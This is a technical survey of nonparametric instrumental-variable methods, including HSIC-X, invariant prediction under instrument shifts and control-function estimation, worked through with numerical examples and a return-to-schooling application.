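| Values of Z | What Z changes in X | Zero correlation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | The mean | Can identify f0 | Can identify f0, often more precisely |
| Infinitely many | Only the spread or shape | Cannot identify f0 | Can identify f0 |
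| m | The mean | Can identify at most m coefficients | Can identify more than m |
| m | Only the spread or shape | Cannot identify f0 | Can identify f0 |

An instrument independent of the noise does not always identify the effect, as the instrument with values −1 and 1 shows. The analyst cannot check identification from X and Z alone, because the independence condition involves the unobserved U. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which X = 2ZH + noise, Y = X − H + noise, and Z is 0 or 1. The variance of X is 1 in one group and 5 in the other, so the instrument looks strong. But Y has the same distribution in both groups, so both a slope of 0 and the true slope of 1 satisfy the independence condition.

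### Where the idea comes from

Econometricians developed most of this theory, often for models more general than Y = f0(X) + U. Saengkyongam and colleagues trace the extra identifying power of independence to 2003 work by Chesher and to *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity* (Imbens and Newey, 2009). Imbens and Newey assume that Z is independent of all the disturbances and that X increases strictly with a single disturbance. A person's rank in the distribution of X among people with the same Z then captures the confounding. The outcome can depend on any number of unobserved variables, but identifying the full response generally requires a continuous instrument strong enough to move anyone across the whole range of X.

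*Identification of Nonseparable Models Using Instruments with Small Support* (Torgovitsky, 2015) shows that a two-valued instrument can be enough if the outcome also increases strictly with a single unobserved variable. The argument is easiest to follow with additive noise. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1, X = V when Z = 0, and X = V/2 when Z = 1. People with Z = 0 and X = 0.8 have V = 0.8, as do people with Z = 1 and X = 0.4, so U has the same distribution in both groups. The difference between their mean outcomes is therefore f0(0.8) − f0(0.4). Comparing people with Z = 0 and X = 0.4 to people with Z = 1 and X = 0.2, who all have V = 0.4, gives f0(0.4) − f0(0.2). Each further comparison halves X, so if f0 is continuous, the differences add up to f0(0.8) − f0(0). The same argument works from any other starting point.

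Torgovitsky's theorem requires the distribution functions of X in two instrument groups to meet somewhere, as they do here at 0. This requirement rules out X = Z + V with a two-valued Z and an unbounded V, where each step has length 1 and a function with period 1 cannot be detected. The cubic above avoids this problem because only constant polynomials are periodic. D'Haultfœuille and Février (2014), in *Identification of Nonseparable Triangular Models with Discrete Instruments*, reach a similar result using group theory. Torgovitsky notes that their approach can cover distribution functions that never meet, but only under an explicit assumption against periodicity.

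*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Independent, Discrete Instruments* (Loh, 2019) bounds the number of solutions when X takes K values and Z takes two. Because U is independent of Z, every power of U has the same mean for both values of Z. Each of these equalities is a polynomial equation in the K unknown values of f0. If no nonempty proper subset of the values of X has the same probability for both values of Z, the first K equations and E[U] = 0 leave at most K! candidates for f0, which is 6 for K = 3.

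Sometimes more than one of those candidates is fully independent of Z. Loh proves that for K ≥ 3 and any positive probabilities of the values of X in the two groups, there is a distribution of the outcome for which two different functions satisfy the independence condition. Such cases are exceptional, because adding the equation for the power K + 1 leaves only f0, except for a set of moments of U that has measure zero. An analyst who relies on independence therefore assumes that the unobserved noise is not one of these exceptions.

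### Measuring dependence with HSIC

*Adaptive estimation for some nonparametric instrumental variable models* (2015) explains why independence is harder to use than a mean restriction. The mean restriction is linear in f, but independence gives a nonlinear equation because f appears inside the distribution of the residual. Dunker and colleagues solve this equation by repeatedly linearizing it around the current estimate, with a penalty that shrinks at each step. Convergence is guaranteed only if the starting point is close enough to f0.

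In the simulations, f0 was a sine curve and Z had two values, so the mean restriction could not have identified f0. With the exact joint density, the method recovered the curve almost perfectly. With an estimated density, the average error, as a share of the error of a constant initial guess, was 0.62 with 1,000 observations, 0.37 with 10,000 and 0.33 with 100,000.

Another approach replaces independence with many covariance conditions, because Z and the residual R are independent if η(Z) and ψ(R) are uncorrelated for all functions η and ψ in a rich enough class. Poirier (2017), in *Efficient estimation in models with independence restrictions*, lets the number of conditions grow with the sample size and attains the best possible precision for a finite set of parameters. The user still has to choose the functions, which Saengkyongam and colleagues consider one reason independence has rarely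 been used in practice.

Their own method, HSIC-X, avoids that choice by minimizing a single measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). To compute it, take every pair of observations and score how similar their residuals are, using a Gaussian kernel such as exp(−(ri − rj)²/2σ²). Score the similarity of their instrument values in the same way. With the scores in matrices K and L, the criterion is

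tr(KCLC),

where C is the matrix that subtracts row and column averages. It is large when pairs with similar instrument values also tend to have unusually similar residuals.

If the similarity scores were the products ri rj and zi zj, the criterion would reduce to the squared sample covariance, up to a constant, and would miss the dependence in the variance-only example. Gaussian kernels detect it because, at a wrong slope, the residuals cluster when z is near 0 and spread out when z is large, so pairs with z near 0 have more similar residuals than average. With these kernels, the population HSIC is zero exactly when the residual and Z are independent.

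HSIC-X chooses the f that minimizes this criterion, where f can be any model trainable by gradient descent, including a neural network. Adding a constant to f does not change the criterion, so the method then shifts f to give the residuals mean zero. A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds a penalty on prediction error and is used mainly for worst-case prediction.

The criterion is not convex in the parameters, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. HSIC-X starts from the least-squares solution, runs gradient descent, and then tests whether the residuals are independent of Z. If the test rejects independence, the algorithm restarts from random parameters, up to a maximum number of attempts. With a weak instrument or a small sample, the test may fail to detect a bad solution, so the algorithm may return a local minimum far from f0.

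### Consistency and confidence sets

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the minimizer converges to f0 uniformly in x as the sample grows. They assume the independence condition for identification, a known and bounded set of functions φ, weights in a closed and bounded set, and fixed, smooth, bounded kernels.

Bounding the weights matters because, with a fixed bandwidth σ, very large weights spread the residuals so far apart that the kernel treats no two as similar, and the criterion approaches zero even though the fit is useless. In practice, HSIC-X guards against this by resetting σ to match the median distance between residuals as they change. The theorem does not cover this adjustment, neural networks, or a straight line over an unbounded range of X. It applies to the exact minimizer, which gradient descent may not find, and gives no rate of convergence.

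Confidence sets do not depend on the optimization. The set contains every candidate θ for which a test at the 5% level does not reject independence between the residuals and Z. If the test has the correct error rate, the set contains the true θ0 with probability 95%, even when the instrument is too poor to identify f0, though the set is then large. The older Anderson–Rubin test works the same way but tests only for correlation. In the variance-only example, a correlation test with the correct error rate would keep any given slope with probability 95%, however large the sample.

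The set can also be empty, which is evidence that no function in the class leaves a residual independent of Z. Two-stage least squares with one instrument and one covariate provides no such check. Torgovitsky points out that one can also test a nonseparable model by checking whether its set of solutions is empty.

### Simulations

The simulations extend the variance-only example to X = Ze + αZ + H, where α controls how strongly Z shifts the mean of X, and Y = f0(X) − 4H + N. Each data set had 1,000 observations, with Z either Gaussian or two-valued. The simulations used a linear f0, −2x, and a nonlinear one that combined 1.5x − 0.2x² with ten Gaussian bumps of random height, giving 12 coefficients to estimate. Saengkyongam and colleagues measured the mean squared distance between the estimate and f0, averaged over only 10 data sets per setting.

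When the method knew the correct functions φ, HSIC-X had a clearly lower error than two-stage least squares in almost every setting. At α = 0, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares, as the theory predicts. When f0 was nonlinear and Z took only two values, it did worse than ordinary least squares at every α, because correlation with a two-valued Z cannot determine 12 coefficients. HSIC-X also had a lower error where both methods identify f0 and the instrument is weak, because it gains precision from the change in variance as well as the change in mean.

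To see how much the lack of convexity matters, Saengkyongam and colleagues also started the optimization at the true parameters, which is impossible with real data. The results were about the same as from the usual start, except for a slight difference with the nonlinear f0 and the two-valued Z. This is encouraging for problems with up to 12 parameters, but it provides little evidence about large networks.

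A second experiment approximated the nonlinear f0 with a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It compared HSIC-X with DeepIV and DeepGMM, two neural-network estimators that use only moment restrictions. HSIC-X had a lower error than both in all settings, and its error approached that of a regression on unconfounded data as α increased. The prediction penalty made little difference. In another test with three or five covariates and a linear f0, HSIC-X improved on least squares when there were fewer instruments than covariates, and otherwise matched two-stage least squares.

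The design suits HSIC-X because Z strongly affects the variance of X in every setting, and the noise is additive and independent of Z, as the method assumes. HSIC-X would have less of an advantage with an instrument that only shifts X.

### The return to schooling

Saengkyongam and colleagues also reanalysed the data on education and earnings that David Card studied in 1995, which cover 3,010 men from a US longitudinal survey. X is years of education, Y is the logarithm of the wage, and Z indicates whether the man grew up near a four-year college. Ability and family background are the obvious hidden confounders.

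| Method | Estimated effect of one year | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

A coefficient of 0.072 corresponds to a wage rise of about 7% per year of education, and 0.160 to about 17%. The HSIC-X confidence set is half as wide as the Anderson–Rubin set for two-stage least squares and, unlike that set, excludes the least-squares estimate. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that two-stage least squares is imprecise here because college proximity has only a weak linear effect on education.

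No experiment has measured the true return, so the narrower set is only as credible as the stronger assumption behind it. Men who grew up near colleges also differ from other men in region and other respects, so the analysis adjusts for observed variables W such as experience, race and geography. Z then needs to be independent of the residual only among men with the same W. Testing that directly is difficult, so Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The first subtracts from Z its prediction from W and assumes that the remainder is independent of W. This assumption cannot hold if Z takes only two values and their probabilities depend on W. The second includes W in the wage equation and requires the remaining noise to be independent of Z and W together. This requirement fails if unexplained wages vary more in some regions than in others, even when the instrument is valid.

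### When the effect differs between people

In the schooling example, the model Y = f0(X) + U gives everyone the same return to an extra year of education. The working-paper version of *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity* argues that worries about confounding often arise because returns differ between people, and that such differences rule out additive noise.

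Requiring the residual to be independent of the instrument can fail when the slope varies between people. Let X = Z + V and Y = (1 + A)X, where A is each person's deviation from the average slope of 1. Let A have mean zero and variance s² and be independent of Z and V, which are standard normal. Requiring only zero correlation between the residual and Z still gives slope 1, the average effect. But for any slope b, the variance of the residual Y − bX at Z = z is (1 − b)² + s²(z² + 1), which depends on z. No slope makes the residual independent of Z, so the confidence set is empty in a large enough sample. In a small sample, HSIC-X returns the slope with the least measured dependence, and the test may not reject independence.

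The weaker condition is more robust here, and it would be sensible to report both estimates. Nonseparable models such as Torgovitsky's allow effects to differ but restrict how they can differ. In an application to class size and test scores, such a model would require a school that does relatively well with small classes to also do relatively well with large ones.

### When the instrument affects the outcome directly

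Independence does not always reveal a violation of the exclusion condition either. Whether it does depends on how Z acts on X. In the report's first example, X = Z + V and Y = X + V. If Z also has a direct effect cZ on the outcome, the slope 1 + c leaves the residual (1 − c)V, which is fully independent of Z. HSIC-X would therefore accept 1 + c as the effect of X, and no test on these data could detect the error. In the variance-only example, no slope would pass the test under the same direct effect, so the violation would be detectable.

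*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) instead lets Z change how the outcome depends on the confounder. Here Z labels one of finitely many environments, such as hospitals or time periods, and need not affect X. The method requires that X have a linear effect with the same slope β in every environment, and that every value of X be possible in every environment.

Suppose Y = βX + λH + noise, where λ differs between two environments and the joint distribution of X and H does not. The procedure first regresses Y on X separately in each environment, which gives βx + λ E[H | X = x]. It then subtracts one curve from the other, which cancels the causal term βx and leaves a contrast proportional to E[H | X = x], the shape of the confounding bias. Finally, it regresses Y on X while holding the contrast and the environment fixed.

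If E[H | X = x] = x² − 1, for instance, people with X = 2 and X = −2 have the same contrast and therefore the same confounding bias, so the difference between their mean outcomes within an environment is 4β. But if X and H are jointly normal, E[H | X = x] is a straight line. The contrast then determines X, and β cannot be estimated. The method would therefore fail in a version of the report's simple Gaussian examples.

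Two assumptions replace the usual conditions on an instrument. The inclusion restriction requires the contrasts to determine the confounding bias, and positivity requires X to keep varying once the contrasts and the environment are fixed. An analyst can check positivity from the data, but not the inclusion restriction. If the restriction fails slightly, the bias is at most δ/√m, where δ measures the part of the confounding bias that the contrasts miss, and m is the smallest remaining variance of X in any direction. The restriction holds, for example, if one environment is free of confounding, even if the analyst does not know which one.

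The contrasts must be estimated, and small errors in them can reveal X and remove the variation the last step needs. Schur and colleagues therefore add random noise scaled to the estimation error to the contrasts, and prove that the resulting estimator is consistent. In six simulated settings, including three that did not enforce the two assumptions, it had the lowest average error of the methods compared once the sample exceeded 2,000.

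They also tested it on viewing data from a short-video platform. In one environment the recommender chose the videos, and in the other they were drawn at random from a pool. The target was the regression coefficients in separate data with random selection. The method's estimates were on average 0.019 away from the target, against 0.095 for the next best method and 0.129 for least squares. One of the two training environments also used random selection, which comes close to the sufficient condition above, although the method's input did not indicate which one.

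Neither approach replaces the other. If Z changes X but not the confounding bias, the bias cancels from the contrasts and the new method generally fails, while a valid instrument may still identify the effect. The new method also estimates a causal slope rather than an invariant predictor, so it has no guarantee for prediction under shifts in Z.

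## Worst-case prediction with residuals independent of the instrument

If the instrument is too poor to identify the causal function f0, more than one function leaves a residual that is independent of Z. These functions are still useful for prediction, because a shift in Z does not change how well they predict. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore look for the most predictive of them.

### Many invariant functions

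They give a small example with two covariates:

X1 = H, X2 = Z + H, Y = f0(X1, X2) + H + N.

Let Z, H and N be independent standard normal variables. The structural function f0(x1, x2) leaves the residual H + N, which has variance 2, while f0(x1, x2) + x1 leaves only N, which has variance 1. Both residuals are independent of Z, and so is the residual of f0 + g(x1) for any function g, because Z does not affect X1. Requiring independence therefore cannot identify f0, however large the sample. Minimizing the prediction error selects f0 + x1, because the covariates carry no information about N and so no function of them predicts better.

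Least squares gives the same function here only because H can be computed exactly from X1. If X1 were a noisy measurement of H, least squares would also use X2 to predict H and would no longer be invariant, as in the first section's example with two covariates.

### Constant risk inside the support of Z

The first theorem concerns interventions that give no probability to any set of Z values that had probability zero in training. If the residual Y − f(X) is independent of Z in the training data, f has the same expected loss under all these interventions as in training. This holds for squared error and any other convex loss applied to the residual.

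The proof considers the average loss at each value of Z separately. An intervention on Z does not change the mechanisms for X and Y, so these averages are the same as in training. They are also all equal, because the residuals are independent of Z, so the overall average loss stays the same however the intervention reweights the values of Z.

A residual with mean zero at every value of Z would not be enough. The step function in the first section had such a residual, but its risk rose when an intervention held Z at 0.

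The condition on the interventions is slightly stricter than staying inside the support. If Z is continuous, fixing it at a single value breaks the condition, since any single value has probability zero in training. If Z is a hospital label, the theorem covers new proportions of patients from the training hospitals but not a new hospital, where a residual that was invariant in training may no longer be invariant.

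### When the best invariant function is worst-case optimal

A constant risk can be high: in the example above, f0 − 5x1 is invariant and has a risk of 37. The best invariant function may also have a higher worst-case risk than a function that is not invariant. When X = Z + V and Y = X + V, the structural function is the best invariant function and has a risk of 1. If the standard deviation of Z is at most 1.73, the line with slope 1.25 has a worst-case risk of 0.75. All of these shifts stay inside the support, because a normal variable can take any value.

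The second theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let XA be the covariates that Z affects, directly or through other covariates, and let XB be the rest. Suppose one of the interventions makes XA independent of H given XB, while X keeps its training support. Then the lowest risk among invariant functions equals the lowest worst-case risk among all functions with a finite mean square.

The proof starts from this special intervention. A function's worst-case risk is at least its risk there. Once XB is known, XA carries no further information about the outcome noise U under this intervention, so for squared error the best predictor is

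f0(x) + φ(xB), where φ(xB) = E[U | XB = xB].

The predictor's residual is U − φ(XB). Z affects neither term, so the residual is independent of Z. The risk is therefore the same under every intervention, by the first theorem, and the predictor attains the lower bound. For other convex losses, the argument uses Jensen's inequality instead of the conditional mean to show that averaging the correction to f0 over XA cannot increase the expected loss.

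The special intervention ensures that predicting U from XA is useless in at least one test distribution. The slope of 1.25 does best in the example above because no such distribution exists there. The support condition ensures that the best predictor under the special intervention is also determined wherever the training data lie. The theorem also requires the variables to have a joint density so that the proof can factor their distribution.

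The condition is demanding because interventions inside the support only reweight values of Z that have already occurred. If one of them removes the confounding, the training data will usually contain some unconfounded cases. In the drug example, a few hospitals might assign doses by a protocol that ignores severity, and the special intervention would send every patient to one of these hospitals. The analyst does not need to know which hospitals they are, but together the hospitals must use the full range of doses.

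If instead X = g(Z) + V, as in most of the models so far, V remains part of X whatever the distribution of Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that when Z acts additively, the condition generally holds only if H does not affect both Y and the covariates that Z affects. So the first theorem still guarantees a constant risk for additive instruments, but the second rarely applies.

### HSIC-X-pen

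To estimate the best invariant function, HSIC-X-pen adds the prediction error to the measure of dependence that HSIC-X minimizes:

HSIC(residuals, Z) + λ Σ ℓ(yi − f(xi)).

With λ = 0, the method cannot distinguish f0 + x1 from f0 − 5x1, since both make the HSIC term zero in the population. With a very large λ, it amounts to ordinary regression. The theorems require a λ close to zero, so that the HSIC term restricts the choice to invariant functions and the prediction loss picks the most predictive one. In a finite sample, however, many functions have almost the same small HSIC, especially if the instrument is weak, and a larger λ stabilizes the estimate.

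Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the largest λ at which a test does not reject independence between the residuals and Z. They adapted this rule from PULSE. The rest of the optimization works as in HSIC-X.

This rule favours prediction over invariance. HSIC is at its minimum at an invariant function, so a small step away raises it at most in proportion to the square of the step's length. If the step is towards the least-squares fit, it usually lowers the prediction error in proportion to its length. Any positive λ therefore moves the solution away from the invariant functions, and in a small sample the test will miss moderate departures. A larger sample allows the test to detect smaller departures, but the paper's consistency theorem covers only HSIC-X with an identifiable f0, not the penalized version.

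### A simulation with shifted instruments

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested HSIC-X-pen on a model with two hidden confounders, H1 and H2:

X1 = H1·1(Z ≤ 3.5) + 0.1Z + 2Z·e1

X2 = H2 + e2

Y = f0(X1, X2) + H1 + H2

H1, H2, e1 and e2 are independent standard normals, and 1(Z ≤ 3.5) is 1 if Z is at most 3.5 and 0 otherwise. Z lies between 0 and 4. On average, seven-eighths of the 3,000 training values of Z fall below 0.5 and only about 54 values exceed 3.5, where H1 no longer affects X1. The test distributions shift Z upwards until almost all of its values are close to 4, which removes the confounding of X1, as the second theorem requires. H2 still affects both X2 and Y, but Z does not affect X2, so the data cannot identify f0.

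The experiment used a linear f0, x1 + x2, and a nonlinear one made of ten Gaussian bumps. Each method had either the correct basis functions or a neural network. For the linear f0 and unlimited training data, the equations imply these risks:

| Predictor | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Risk in training | Risk at the strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 4.80 |
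| Anchor regression, γ = 100 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 4.07 |
| Structural function | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best invariant function | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The reported results fit this pattern. HSIC-X-pen and the structural function were much more robust than least squares and anchor regression. The structural function was the most stable predictor, but it did poorly under weak shifts because it does not use the information X2 contains about H2. HSIC-X-pen used that information and outperformed anchor regression in most cases.

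The experimenters supplied the structural function in this comparison, and no method could have learned it from these data. The best invariant function has lower risk than the structural function at every shift, so HSIC-X-pen's greater instability must come from estimation and the choice of λ.

The comparison with anchor regression is less informative. Z acts mainly on the variance of X1, and its effect on the mean explains only about 0.13% of that variance, so even γ = 100 barely changes the least-squares coefficients. With unlimited data, a much larger γ would lead to the best invariant function in the linear case, but 3,000 observations provide little information about such a weak effect. The experiment shows that the method can work when the conditions of the second theorem hold, but an additive instrument would have been a harder test.

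### Invariant functions and invariant subsets

Another approach is to look for a subset of the covariates instead of a function. A subset is invariant if the distribution of Y given those covariates is the same in every environment, and the predictor is then the conditional mean of Y given the subset. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies this approach for cases where people react to the predictor. For example, if an insurer's premium depends on a car's colour, buyers can choose another colour and pay less without becoming less likely to make a claim.

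Under hidden confounding, there may be no subset of the predictors given which the distribution of Y is invariant. For example, if X = Z + V and Y = X + V, where V is hidden, a shift in Z changes both the distribution of Y and its distribution given X, so neither the empty set nor {X} gives invariance. The residual from the structural function, Y − X = V, still has the same distribution when Z shifts.

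Even where invariant subsets of the covariates exist, an invariant function of the covariates can predict more accurately than those subsets do. Kühne and colleagues give an example with three covariates and hidden common causes. For one value of the example's parameter, the best predictors from two invariant subsets have risks of 0.80 and 0.75. The two subsets together are not invariant, but a function that uses two of the covariates only through their difference is invariant and has a risk of 0.63.

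But subsets can be safer when the shifts take a new form. Let Y, e1 and e2 be independent standard normals, and let

X1 = δ + Y + e1, X2 = δ + e2,

where δ differs between environments. Subtracting X2 from X1 cancels δ, so (x1 − x2)/3 is an invariant function, with a risk of 2/3. The invariant subsets contain no information about Y, and their predictor is the constant 0, with a risk of 1. Now suppose someone replaces X1 with pure noise and leaves X2 alone. The risk of the function becomes 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is 2.22 for δ = 3, while the constant still has a risk of 1. This does not contradict the first theorem, because the intervention changes how X1 responds to the environment, not just the distribution of environments.

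An invariant function is therefore the better choice if future shifts will act on the covariates as past ones did. A subset is safer if people can change covariates one at a time, and it is also easier to audit. Kühne and colleagues tested subsets on a laboratory light tunnel where they suspect background light acted as a hidden confounder. From three training environments, their method selected the light settings and one pair of sensors that nobody could manipulate. Under all but the weakest interventions, it tied for the lowest error with a predictor given the same variables in advance. The predictor that used every variable did worst under strong interventions.

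### Where a usable Z might come from

For prediction, Z need not be rich enough to identify f0, but it must still be unrelated to H and affect Y only through X. A label for the environment, such as a hospital or a time period, is the easiest candidate to find. A hospital label qualifies if hospitals differ in how they treat or measure patients, but not if some admit sicker patients and the records don't show it.

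When Z takes only a few values, the worst-case risk over all new proportions is the largest risk in any one group. A forecaster can minimize that risk directly, which is simpler than requiring independent residuals. If the second theorem applies, the best invariant function does equally well; otherwise, the direct approach may do better. When Z is continuous, there are too few observations at each value to estimate these risks separately.

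Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, propose that analysts create such a variable themselves by data augmentation. This means adding altered copies of the training inputs, such as rotated photographs, whose correct outcome is unchanged. The angle of rotation, G, is random, so it is independent of H. G changes X, as an instrument does, but it has no effect on Y, whereas an instrument changes Y through X. A constant predictor therefore satisfies the moment condition as well as f0 does, so G cannot identify f0.

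Akbar and colleagues therefore minimize the usual instrumental-variable loss plus α times the ordinary prediction error. In linear Gaussian models this is anchor regression on the augmented data, with γ = 1 + 1/α.

Suppose Y = X1 + H and X2 = H + e, where X1, H and e are independent standard normals. Least squares gives the predictor x1 + ½x2. An analyst who knows that X2 has no effect on Y can add standard normal noise to X2 in training. This moves the coefficient of x2 closer to its structural value of 0, to 1/3 with least squares and to 1/5 with the combined loss at α = ½. But if X2 never shifts in practice, the predictor with coefficient 1/5 has a risk of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the original least squares predictor.

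The augmentation must also alter covariates that carry the confounding, or it will not reduce the bias. Choosing α is difficult too, because cross-validation on the training distribution does not measure performance under a shift.

Akbar and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets from an optical device in which a hidden variable controlled two lights, one affecting the images and the other the voltage to be predicted. They measured the distance from the structural function on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no better than assuming no effect. Least squares scored 0.83. Augmentation with random noise reduced this to 0.71, and the combined loss reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on how α was chosen. Augmentation alone scored 0.62 with rotations and flips and 0.51 with shuffled pixels, and the combined loss was no better in either case. The standard errors were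 about 0.08, so most of the improvement came from the augmentation.

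## Control functions: regressing on the covariates and the first-stage residual

The methods so far fit a function whose residual is unrelated to Z. Control functions instead recover f0 from an ordinary regression. The confounding enters X through V, the part of X that Z does not account for. Unlike H, V can be estimated from the training data, and adding it to the regression of Y on X removes the bias.

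### The triangular model

Newey, Powell and Vella (1999), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models*, start from

X = h(Z) + V, Y = f0(X) + U,

E[V | Z] = 0, E[U | V, Z] = E[U | V].

Econometricians call the system triangular because Z affects X and X affects Y, but not the reverse. Gnecco and colleagues also credit the approach to a 1995 paper by Ng and Pinkse. The first condition makes h(Z) the conditional mean of X, so a regression of X on Z can estimate it. The second condition means that Z provides no further information about the mean of U once V is known. Both conditions hold if Z is jointly independent of U and V, but they are weaker than independence because they allow the variance of U to change with Z.

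The expected outcome given X and V is then

E[Y | X, V] = f0(X) + E[U | X, V]

= f0(X) + E[ E[U | V, Z] | X, V ]

= f0(X) + E[ E[U | V] | X, V ]

= f0(X) + γ0(V).

The first line substitutes the outcome equation. The second holds because V and Z together determine X, so we can average U given V and Z, then average the result given X and V. The third uses the condition on U, and the last holds because E[U | V] is a function of V alone. This function is the control function γ0.

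To estimate f0, the analyst first regresses X on Z with any flexible method and keeps the residuals as estimates of V. The analyst then fits Y as the sum of a function of X and a function of these residuals. The fitted function of X is the estimate of f0. In the report's first example, where X = Z + V and Y = X + V, the second regression recovers the structural slope of 1 on X. If both steps use only linear functions, the estimate is the same as that from two-stage least squares.

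Newey and colleagues use series approximations in both steps. They prove that the estimator is consistent and asymptotically normal, and derive its rates of convergence.

### Why not solve the moment condition directly?

Newey and Powell (2003), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models*, require no model of the first stage, only that U has mean zero at every value of Z. This implies

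E[Y | Z] = E[f0(X) | Z],

and the analyst must solve the equation for f0. The solution is unique under a condition called completeness: no function of X except zero has conditional mean zero at every value of Z.

Even with a unique solution, the problem is ill-posed, meaning that small errors in estimating E[Y | Z] can cause large errors in estimating f0. Suppose X = Z + V with V standard normal, and add the wave sin(4x) to f0. Averaging over V shrinks the wave by a factor of e⁻⁸, so E[Y | Z] changes by at most about 0.0003, which is too little to detect in any realistic sample. In the regression of Y on X and V, the wave keeps its full height of 1 because that regression holds X fixed instead of averaging over it. As Gnecco and colleagues point out, the second step can therefore use standard tools such as nearest neighbours or regression trees.

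A weak instrument still makes it hard to separate the effect of X from that of V in the second step. If X = 0.05Z + V, for example, people with the same V have almost the same X. Han (2019) analyses how weak instruments affect identification, estimation and inference in this model, and develops estimators for that case.

### When does the sum split in only one way?

The data determine the sum f0(X) + γ0(V), but f0 is useful only if the sum splits uniquely. Suppose another pair, f and γ, has the same sum, and let δ = f − f0. Then

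δ(h(z) + v) = γ0(v) − γ(v)

for all possible z and v. The right-hand side does not depend on z, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to z must be zero:

δ′(h(z) + v) h′(z) = 0.

δ′ must be zero wherever h′(z) is nonzero. With several covariates, the same argument requires the matrix of derivatives of h to have rank equal to the number of covariates, which is possible only if there are at least as many instruments as covariates.

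If the derivative of δ is zero, δ is constant on each connected piece of the support, but the constant can differ between pieces. For example, suppose Z lies between 0 and 1, and V lies between −6 and −5 or between 5 and 6, with equal probability. Changing Z cannot move X from the lower group of values to the upper one. Raising f0 by 1 in the upper group, lowering it by 1 in the lower group, and making the opposite changes to γ0 therefore leaves their sum unchanged. If the support is connected, δ is a single constant, and requiring γ0(V) to have mean zero makes it zero.

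### A periodic function that no sample can reveal

The argument breaks down for a discrete instrument, because there is no derivative in z. Let Z be −1 or 1 and X = Z + V. Shifting the argument of sin(πv) by 1 in either direction reverses its sign, so

sin(πX) = −sin(πV)

for both values of Z. Adding sin(πx) to f0 and sin(πv) to γ0 therefore leaves the sum unchanged. If V can take any value, the same is true of every function with period 2. Full independence does not help either: if Z is independent of U and V, the false function leaves the residual U + sin(πV), which is also independent of Z, so HSIC-X would accept it. If someone then assigned X at random over a wide range, the false function would add about 0.5 to the risk.

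Requiring γ0 to be linear removes the ambiguity. If γ0 and γ are both linear through the origin, their difference is cv for some constant c, and the equation for δ becomes δ(v + 1) = cv and δ(v − 1) = cv. The first gives δ(x) = c(x − 1) and the second gives δ(x) = c(x + 1), which agree only if c = 0. Higher-degree polynomials also work because they are not periodic. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (2025) proves more generally that if the control variable enters through known functions, even a two-valued instrument can identify average effects, including in models without additive noise.

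A wrong choice of functions biases the estimate, however. *General Control Functions for Causal Effect Estimation from Instrumental Variables* (Puli and Ranganath, 2020) gives an example with Z and H standard normal, X = Z + H and Y = X² + H² + noise. Here V equals H, and γ0 is quadratic. A regression of Y on X² and V gives X² a coefficient of 1.25 instead of 1. Leaving V out also gives 1.25, because V is uncorrelated with both X² and V². Adding V² gives the correct value of 1.

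### The condition on the outcome noise

Kim and Petrin (2022) compare the two approaches in *A Generalized Non-Parametric Instrumental Variable-Control Function Approach to Estimation in Nonlinear Settings*. They raise the main objection to control functions, which is that the condition E[U | V, Z] = E[U | V] is hard to justify in many economic settings, even when the instrument is sound.

The return to education is one such setting. Suppose people who stay in education longer than Z predicts also gain more from each year:

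X = Z + V, Y = X + ½XV,

with Z and V standard normal. The average effect of setting X to x is f0(x) = x, and the noise is U = ½XV. Its mean given V and Z is ½(Z + V)V, which depends on Z. The least-squares predictor is x + x²/4, so confounding makes a straight line look curved. The two-step estimator converges to x + x²/6 plus a constant, which removes only a third of the false curvature.

Kim and Petrin let the control function depend on both V and Z, and impose the condition E[U | Z] = 0 from nonparametric instrumental-variable regression, so the control function must average to zero at every value of Z. In the example, the intercept absorbs the mean of U, which is ½, and the remaining control function, ½(ZV + V² − 1), meets this restriction.

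This again requires a stronger condition on the instrument. If f and f0 both fit, then E[f(X) − f0(X) | Z] = 0, so ruling out every f except f0 requires completeness, as in nonparametric instrumental-variable regression.

### Controlling for a rank

For models without additive noise in either equation, Imbens and Newey replace the first-stage residual with the rank introduced earlier, C = F(X | Z), where F is the distribution function of X among people with the same Z. For example, if X = Z(1 + H) with Z positive, the first-stage residual is ZH, which mixes the confounder H with the instrument Z, while the rank depends only on H.

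The analyst estimates C, regresses Y on X and C without assuming that their effects are additive, and averages the fitted outcome at each x over all ranks from 0 to 1. This gives the average structural function, the mean outcome if everyone's X were set to x. It replaces f0 when the noise is not additive. In the schooling example, the regression gives E[Y | X = x, V = v] = x + ½xv, and averaging over V gives x, the correct answer.

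The averaging requires people of every rank at every value of X. Suppose X = Z + V and Z lies between 0 and 3. Anyone with X = 1 has V between −2 and 1, so the data contain no outcomes for people with X = 1 and V = 2. *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions* (2018) notes that a discrete instrument can never meet this requirement. Imbens and Newey derive bounds for cases where the requirement fails. Estimating the average effect of a small increase in everyone's X does not require it, because that effect depends only on the slope at values of X and C that occur together.

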